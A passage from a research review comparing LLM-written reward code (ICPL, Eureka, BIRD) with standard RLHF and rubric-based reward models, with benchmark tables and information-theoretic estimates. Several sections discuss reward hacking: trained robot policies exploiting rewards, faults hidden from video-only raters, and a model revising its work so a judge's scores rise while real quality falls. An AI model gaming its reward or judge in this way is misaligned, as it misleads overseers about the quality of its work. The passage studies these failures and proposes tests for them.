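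Of 67 trained policies on HumanoidBench, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. People can easily see a robot flailing its limbs, even when its score is high, but they have much more trouble seeing how hard it presses on someone's arm.

A model that evaluates videos needs the same safeguards. In the BIRD study, an automatic judge scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome of the task. People noticed the problem and had the clips rendered again. Their most useful contribution was checking whether the clips showed the outcome, which matters just as much when the judge is a person.

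### Does human feedback reduce reward hacking or hide it?

There seems to be no controlled test of whether human feedback makes reward functions written by language models safer. BIRD includes versions of several methods that normally use human feedback, but its main experiments replace people with benchmark scores or a model. Wang and colleagues caution that their automatic warnings of reward hacking do not prove that it occurred. Studies with human participants mostly measured preferences and task scores, which can improve while a hidden fault remains.

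Human feedback is likely to reduce obvious reward hacking, because a person can notice it in a video, as with the squat jumps in the Eureka dialogue, and can object to behaviour that no one thought to forbid.

But a correction often adds another term to the reward function. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that each added term gives the policy something new to exploit. If the person giving feedback checks only the next video, the exploits most likely to remain are those the video doesn't show. This may have happened with the simulated car that Hazra and colleagues trained, which looked good in short clips but soon failed in heavier traffic.

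The reward writer could also learn to satisfy the judge within a single conversation, even though its weights stay fixed. Another survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), describes an experiment in which one language model repeatedly revised its work after a second model judged it. The judge's scores rose while the work's true quality fell. The cycle of judgement and revision is similar to the one in ICPL and RDA, although the experiment didn't involve robots or human judges.

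Researchers could run a direct test in a simulator that measures harm, such as Assistax. They could start with reward functions that lead a robot to press too hard, then randomly assign each function to one of three groups. The first group would be revised without human feedback, the second with feedback from people who see only videos, and the third with feedback from people who also see the code and the force readings. All groups would have the same number of training runs. If people who saw only videos gave better ratings to robots trained with the revised functions while the forces stayed the same or rose, their feedback would have hidden the problem.

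## Comparison with standard RLHF

Standard RLHF and a reward writer can start from the same human judgement, such as a preference for one video over another, but they differ in what they produce from it and what that costs. For robots, the two approaches compare as follows:

| | Standard RLHF | Language model as reward writer |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A reward model and a policy | Reward code, with a new policy for each version |
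| Human effort | Hundreds or thousands of quick comparisons | A few remarks, or 49 comparisons in ICPL, with long waits |
| Compute | Usually one policy, which trains alongside the reward model | 30 policies in an ICPL session, up to 80 in a Eureka search |
| Expressive range | Any pattern in the input that the comparisons reveal | Whatever a program can compute from the available variables |
| Inspection | Tests on examples | Tests, plus reading the code, where people still miss errors |

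The biggest claims are about saving human effort. ICPL used 11 typed answers from volunteers and beat some reward models that had learned from 15,000 comparisons. Counting the information in those answers shows where the saving comes from.

### How much 49 comparisons can convey

Each round of ICPL has 30 possible answers, so one answer carries at most log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. (A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely.) Five rounds give at most 24.5 bits, and the final choice among the five winners adds at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, so a session yields at most 27 bits.

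Only part of this reaches the language model. It has already written its last reward function when the person makes the fifth choice, so only four choices enter a prompt. Together they can take 30⁴ = 810,000 different forms, which is slightly under 20 bits. There are about 5.4 million ways to pick four of the 108 numbers in the humanoid's state. Even if the choices were used only to identify variables, they couldn't single out the four that belong in the reward function, and they would provide no information about the formulas, constants and weights.

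In practice the answers carry less information, because some outcomes are much more likely than others. In the humanoid session described earlier, two of the first six robots were mostly spinning. If one of those two was sure to be the worst and any of the other four could have been the best, the choice of best and worst had eight likely outcomes and carried 3 bits of information.

The rest of the reward function has to come from the task description, the simulator's code, the training records and GPT-4's existing knowledge. The training records are long, but they describe only what a policy did, not what the person wants. Most of the content must therefore come from what GPT-4 already knows, for example that running means moving the torso forward without falling. This fits the open-loop results, in which GPT-4 achieved much of ICPL's lead on several tasks without feedback.

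A baseline reward model that receives 49 separate comparisons gets up to 49 bits of information, nearly twice as many as a full ICPL session provides, but it performed far worse than ICPL. ICPL's advantage is that the language model needs so little information, not that the question ICPL asks the person is especially informative.

If this is right, the saving should shrink where the language model's knowledge is poor, such as for a robot with an unusual body. An easy test would be to rename the simulator's variables to x1 through x108 and delete the comments. A neural reward model never uses the names, so its results wouldn't change, but GPT-4 would have to infer from the training records which number is the torso's height.

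A remark in plain words can convey more information than a choice. If a person names one of 108 variables and says whether to raise or lower it, there are 216 possible remarks, or 7.8 bits of information. That is more than a whole round of ICPL provides, as long as the person knows what to ask for and the language model understands it.

### The price in training runs

ICPL trains 30 policies to collect 27 bits of human feedback. On the humanoid task, this training took 16.4 hours, or about 36 minutes per bit.

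Using more computing to save human work can still be worthwhile, because computing is usually cheaper than people's time. Suppose someone needs 10 seconds to compare two clips and 30 seconds for each ICPL video. Then 1,500 comparisons take a little over four hours and 30 videos take 15 minutes. Under these assumptions, ICPL cuts a person's work by a factor of about 17, which is less than the factor of 31 in the number of comparisons. ICPL needs about 14 more hours of computing than PrefPPO and no more computing than PEBBLE, two of the baselines that learn a reward model.

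ICPL participants wait several hours between answers, which Yu and colleagues list as a limitation of the method. In standard RLHF, participants receive new clips while the policy trains. Training the six policies of a round on six processors would shorten each wait, but the rounds would still have to run one after another.

Yu and colleagues suggest training one agent continuously while the reward function changes, instead of starting again each time. This would save much of the computation but make the videos harder to interpret. A robot that had learned to hop under the old reward might keep hopping for a while under the new one, and the person would blame the new code.

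### Baselines that start from nothing

In their published comparison, Yu and colleagues compare ICPL with reward models that start from random weights, which they present as the norm in the field. They cite an earlier benchmark in which even learning a reward for pressing a button took more than 10,000 comparisons, and they take two of their three baselines from that benchmark.

A reward model for the humanoid takes 108 numbers as input, in an order specific to one simulator. Nobody has a large collection of human judgements about such lists, so there is little to pretrain the model on. Reward models for chatbots, by contrast, usually start from a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text. ICPL's claimed 30-fold saving therefore applies to robots whose reward models are trained from scratch and can't be carried over to RLHF in general.

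The comparison also combines two changes, because ICPL replaces a neural network reward model with code and adds GPT-4's knowledge. Separating their effects would require testing ICPL against a reward model that has access to similar knowledge.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Preferences*, trained a reward model that gets such knowledge indirectly. Their agents act in small grid worlds, including one where the agent must pick up a key and open a door. A program turns each attempt into a short description that includes whether the agent succeeded, how many steps it took and how often it dropped the key. A language model reads two descriptions and picks the better attempt, and a small neural network learns to predict these choices with the formula from standard RLHF. The team used Mixtral 8×7B and Qwen-max as the language models.

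Agents trained with this reward learned the task in about 50,000 steps, less than half as many as with the environment's own reward. When the prompt included an arbitrary wish that the agent drop the key exactly three times, the agent learned to do roughly that too. So a language model can pass its knowledge to a neural reward model through its preferences.

The experiment doesn't show whether code or a network uses that knowledge better. Shen and colleagues compared their method with the original reward, a hand-shaped reward and a method for training under constraints, but not with generated reward code. The task is also too simple to reveal a difference, because the network has only three inputs, all chosen by people. One line of code could reward success and subtract both a penalty for each step and the squared difference between the number of drops and three.

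A fairer test on the ICPL tasks would be to have GPT-4 write a list of reward terms, with their weights then fitted to the 49 comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula. Clark and colleagues did something similar when they fitted five gait parameters to a user's ranking. If the fitted version matched ICPL, ICPL's performance would be mostly due to GPT-4's first draft, and the later rounds of rewriting would seem less necessary.

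### Where code runs out

A reward function can only use variables that the environment supplies, whether a person or a language model writes it. Ma and colleagues treat this condition as easy to meet. The source code usually exposes the variables, and engineers can provide them through a programming interface when the source code isn't available.

A program can turn the variables available for a gait into a decent approximation of "upright" or "smooth". The tone of a chatbot's reply is harder to score because the only variable is the text itself. A program can count its words, check its format and search it for phrases. But a program that adds a point for "thank you" and subtracts one for every word on a list of insults would give full marks to "Thank you for finally asking something sensible", even though the reply is condescending.

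A neural reward model can learn from examples to recognise such a reply as rude. A program could also recognise it by prompting a language model to judge whether the reply is condescending. But the reward would then depend almost entirely on the wording of that prompt rather than on the rest of the program.

The amount of training required is another obstacle to copying ICPL for chatbots, since developers would have to fine-tune a language model 30 times to collect the 27 bits of feedback. Proposed rewards for text can be tested with less computation. Large datasets already record which of two replies to the same prompt people or other models chose, so a system can check whether a proposed criterion matches those choices before it trains any policy.

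### From preferences to written criteria

Several teams have built on this idea with systems that turn recorded preferences into a rubric, a list of criteria in plain language. A language model judge then uses the rubric to choose the better of two replies. Inverse Constitutional AI, which Arduin Findeis and colleagues published in 2024, is an early example that extracts general principles from preferences.

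Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, add a check on every criterion and a way to remove duplicates. (This team from Alibaba and Ant Group is not the one behind Text2Reward.) No model's weights change at any point. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model, Qwen3-32B, reads a prompt, two replies and the recorded preference, and writes criteria that would explain the preference.
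2. A judge applies those criteria to the same two replies. If it picks the wrong one, the model revises the criteria, up to ten times.
3. After every ten pairs, an algorithm selects a varied set from all the criteria so far.
4. When new pairs stop adding anything, the model sorts the selected criteria under five headings.

On the main dataset, HelpSteer3, which contains human preferences, the procedure stopped after seven batches. By then it had used 70 preference pairs and kept about 60 criteria.

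Step 3 relies on a measure called the coding rate. Another model turns each criterion into a vector, a list of numbers, so that criteria with similar meanings point in similar directions. For n criteria, with their vectors as the columns of a matrix E, the coding rate is

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

where I is the identity matrix and ε is a tolerance, set to 0.5. The formula is easier to follow with two criteria. If both vectors have length 1 and c is the cosine of the angle between them, the determinant is 9 − 4c². With natural logarithms, the measure behaves like this:

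| Set of criteria | Coding rate |
|---|---|
| One criterion | 0.80 |
| The same criterion twice | 0.80 |
| Two similar criteria (c = 0.9) | 0.88 |
| Two unrelated criteria (c = 0) | 1.10 |
| Two unrelated criteria and a copy of one of them | 1.07 |

Copying a single criterion does not raise the rate, and adding a copy to the larger set lowers it. The algorithm adds whichever criterion raises the rate most and stops when the gain becomes too small. On the real data, the gain turned negative in the sixth batch.

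The coding rate measures variety, not whether a criterion is right. An eccentric criterion that explains one person's odd choice lies far from the others and so scores well. Step 2 is a weak safeguard against such criteria, because it tests each criterion on the pair that produced it. Still, the selection seems to help. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, accuracy on the RewardBench2 benchmark was 82.3% with the selected criteria and 79.1% with criteria picked at random. Compared with revising blindly, the check in step 2 added only 0.3 points on RewardBench2 but 2.3 points on another benchmark, RM-Bench.

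The finished rubric covers factual accuracy, compliance with the user's requirements, clear structure, complete coverage and faithfulness to the context. Each heading has specific checks, such as stating uncertainty instead of guessing. These are sensible, but a person could have written most of them without looking at the data. As with ICPL, the choices carry little information. There are 70 of them, so they carry at most 70 bits, far too few to specify several paragraphs of text. Most of the rubric must come from what Qwen3-32B had already learned about good replies and from the replies it was given.

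### Seventy preferences against 26 million

Xie, Huang and colleagues tested the rubric with several judges, on four benchmarks that measure how often a judge or reward model recognises the better reply. These are the results, in per cent, for the small model Qwen3-8B and for two reward models from the Skywork series, which learned from preferences in the usual way:

| Judge or reward model | RewardBench2 | Average of four benchmarks |
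|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no rubric | 74.37 | 81.84 |
| Qwen3-8B, five sample preferences in the prompt | 72.57 | 79.32 |
| Qwen3-8B, judging instructions written by experts | 78.93 | 82.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, Inverse Constitutional AI | 79.73 | 84.45 |
| Qwen3-8B, rubric from 70 preferences | 80.91 | 84.60 |
| Skywork reward model based on Qwen3-8B | 78.20 | 81.98 |
| Skywork reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B | 86.50 | 90.93 |

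The main comparison is between 80.91% and 78.20%. The paper's reported 370,000-fold reduction in data is relative to the 26 million preference pairs used to train the Skywork model based on Qwen3-8B.

That figure overstates how much the 70 preferences contributed. Without a rubric or preference data, Qwen3-8B already averaged 81.84%, almost the same as the Skywork model's 81.98%. On RM-Bench, it was 4.3 points ahead without a rubric, and the rubric added another 1.4. Qwen3-8B also reasons step by step before it answers, and its RewardBench2 score is based on the majority verdict of ten attempts. This takes much more computation per judgement than a single pass through a reward model, as Xie, Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

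The gain from the rubric itself looks reliable. Across five repeats of the whole procedure with different preference pairs, Qwen3-8B with a rubric averaged 80.8% on RewardBench2, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, compared with 74.4% without one. None of the robot experiments tested repeatability as thoroughly.

The quality of the criteria appears to matter more than their source. The expert-written instructions used no preference data and achieved 70% of the rubric's gain on RewardBench2, although they lowered accuracy on the older RewardBench by 7 points. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, they beat the rubric on RewardBench2, 83.2% to 82.3%. Criteria learned from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rather than people scored the replies, were almost as good as those learned from human preferences (an average of 84.42% with Qwen3-8B). Inverse Constitutional AI came within 0.15 points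 of the rubric on average, so the rubric's more complex method added little accuracy for this judge.

Qwen3-8B became a worse judge when five raw preferences were added to its prompt, but it improved considerably when given a written account of what such preferences have in common.

The Skywork model based on Llama-3.1-8B, in the last row of the table, however, had a higher average than any judge with a rubric, including much larger models such as Claude 4 Sonnet (88.85%). Without training, Llama-3.1-8B was a poor judge, scoring 43.8% on RewardBench2 and 45.4% with the rubric. A model of the same family and size reached 86.5% after training on preferences.

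This is the best available support for the argument about prior knowledge, although it comes from chatbots, not robots. A rubric helps a judge use an ability it already has, while training on a large set of preferences can create that ability by changing the model's weights.

The same numbers show that reading a rubric gives only a limited understanding of how it will be applied, since Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B reached very different verdicts using identical words. In one example, a judge applied the heading about compliance with requirements to the return type of a C++ function, which the rubric never mentions. The judgement was good, but it came from the judge's weights. Unlike a line of reward code, which means the same thing on every computer, a written criterion depends on how a particular judge interprets it.

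### Training a chatbot on the criteria

A judge that recognises better replies is useful for training only if a policy improves by learning from its verdicts. Xie, Huang and colleagues had a judge compare pairs of replies using their rubric, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the results with direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy's weights change, as in standard RLHF, while the judge's stay fixed.

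On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares a chatbot's replies with those of a reference model, the chatbot trained with the rubric had a win rate of 54.2%, slightly below the 55.1% of one trained with Skywork's verdicts. After a correction for length and style, the rates were 57.0% for the rubric and 50.3% for Skywork. The correction is reasonable because judges tend to favor long, well-formatted replies, and the rubric's demand for clarity may have helped. But the figures for the other chatbots come from a different paper, and small differences in training could explain part of the gap. On AlpacaEval, a similar benchmark, the corrected win rates were nearly equal, at 42.2% and 41.5%.

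*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with a judge that can process images as well as text. The judge's preferred output receives a fixed positive reward, and the other receives a fixed negative one. This is simple, but the reward is the same whether the preferred output is slightly or clearly better.

Scoring each criterion separately gives more fine-grained rewards. *Autorubric* (2026) does this with about seven expert-written criteria for each of 402 prompts, using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Judging cost about $12 for the whole training run. The average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the last two passes. If all criteria count equally, the chatbot met about two more criteria in every five replies by the third pass. The largest gains were in style, phrasing and format, while some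 criteria about content and facts remained unmet. A chatbot can fix its format more easily than it can acquire knowledge, so training on a rubric that mixes the two may mostly improve style and format.

A fixed rubric based on old replies also misses faults that appear only during training, whereas people in ICPL always judge the newest behaviour. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) addresses this by comparing pairs of replies during training and adding criteria for any new errors or strengths. It reports gains of up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written rubrics alone, on tests that include Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

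Other work from 2026 drops the fixed weights. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to judge with them, and it rewards both when the verdict matches the recorded preference. *C2* (2026) trains a judge on both helpful and misleading rubrics. Its procedure produced at least one of each for 4,903 of 5,000 preference pairs with one model and 4,648 with another. Misleading rubrics are evidently easy to generate, which is a good reason to test a rubric before using it as a reward.

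### Training the reward writer on corrections

Robotics also has an intermediate approach, in which people correct reward code in plain language and their corrections are later used to train the model that writes it. *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) builds on Language to Rewards, so a planner carries out each reward function immediately, without training a policy. The median exchange took 56 seconds. PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023, wrote the reward code.

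Thirty-five people who were neither researchers nor engineers taught 78 tasks to five types of robot, mostly in simulation. In each session, a person gave an instruction, watched the robot and typed corrections, with at most seven rounds of feedback. The person then marked the session as a success or a failure. The team fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on 299 successful sessions, adding reworded copies of the users' messages to enlarge the set. Including the failed sessions made the results much worse.

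The model was fine-tuned in two ways. One version learned to predict the final, successful code directly from the conversation so far. The other, which gives the method its name, learned to predict the rest of the conversation, including what the person would type next. Before each reply, this second version writes eight possible continuations and picks the one that reaches success in the fewest turns. It sends the robot only the next piece of code from that continuation, then repeats the process after the person's real response. The robot's planner does the same with movements instead of messages.

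The test used 27 tasks that were not in the training data, and users didn't know which version they were talking to. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of sessions that succeeded after a failed first attempt:

| Version of PaLM 2-S | Success | At the first attempt | After corrections | Failed first attempts that people put right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 39.4% | 17.5% | 21.9% | 27% |
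| Prompt with similar past sessions | 51.9% | 27.9% | 24.0% | 33% |
| Fine-tuned on final code | 59.4% | 41.7% | 17.8% | 31% |
| Fine-tuned on whole conversations | 66.3% | 34.8% | 31.5% | 48% |

With prompting alone, corrections led to success in about a quarter of the sessions that started badly. A single published dialogue can't show how often corrections succeed. Users also rated each reply after the first, and judged only 18% to be correct responses to what they had just said. Fine-tuning on whole conversations raised this share to 27% and reduced the average number of exchanges in successful sessions from 2.4 to 1.9.

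The overall 27-point gain is probably too large to be luck. The team collected roughly 350 evaluation sessions for each version, which suggests about 120 on the unseen tasks. That would give a margin of error of about 12 points for the difference between two versions. The 7-point gap between the two kinds of fine-tuning is less certain.

Adding similar past sessions to the prompt, without changing the model's weights, produced 12.5 of the 27 points of improvement. Nearly all of that came from better first attempts, and people were hardly more successful at correcting the failures. Training on whole conversations raised the success rate of corrections the most, probably because only this version was trained to respond to them.

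Two other factors complicate the comparison. The version trained on whole conversations also searches through eight continuations, so it uses more computation per reply. During training, the team labelled the sessions of the most successful teachers, then gave every later conversation the same label so that the model would respond as it would to an expert teacher. In a test on two of the robots, success on unseen tasks fell by 10.5 points without these labels.

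The improvement carried over to new robots. When Liang and colleagues trained the model only on sessions with three of the robots, its success rate on the other two was 31.5 points higher than the original model's, even though those two have different commands. On two real robots, average success over eight tasks rose from 54% to 75%, with only four or five sessions per task.

Compared with ICPL, this approach puts human effort into a shared collection of sessions instead of into each new task. The 299 sessions took many hours, but later users benefit from them without repeating the same corrections. In ICPL, one volunteer's corrections don't carry over to the next volunteer unless someone copies them into the prompt.

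It is unclear how much the method would improve with more feedback. After a second round of training on new sessions collected with the fine-tuned models, success on unseen tasks fell slightly, by 1.9 points for the version trained on whole conversations. PaLM 2-S also failed more than 80% of first attempts before fine-tuning. A newer model that writes better reward code from the prompt alone would have less to gain from this kind of training.
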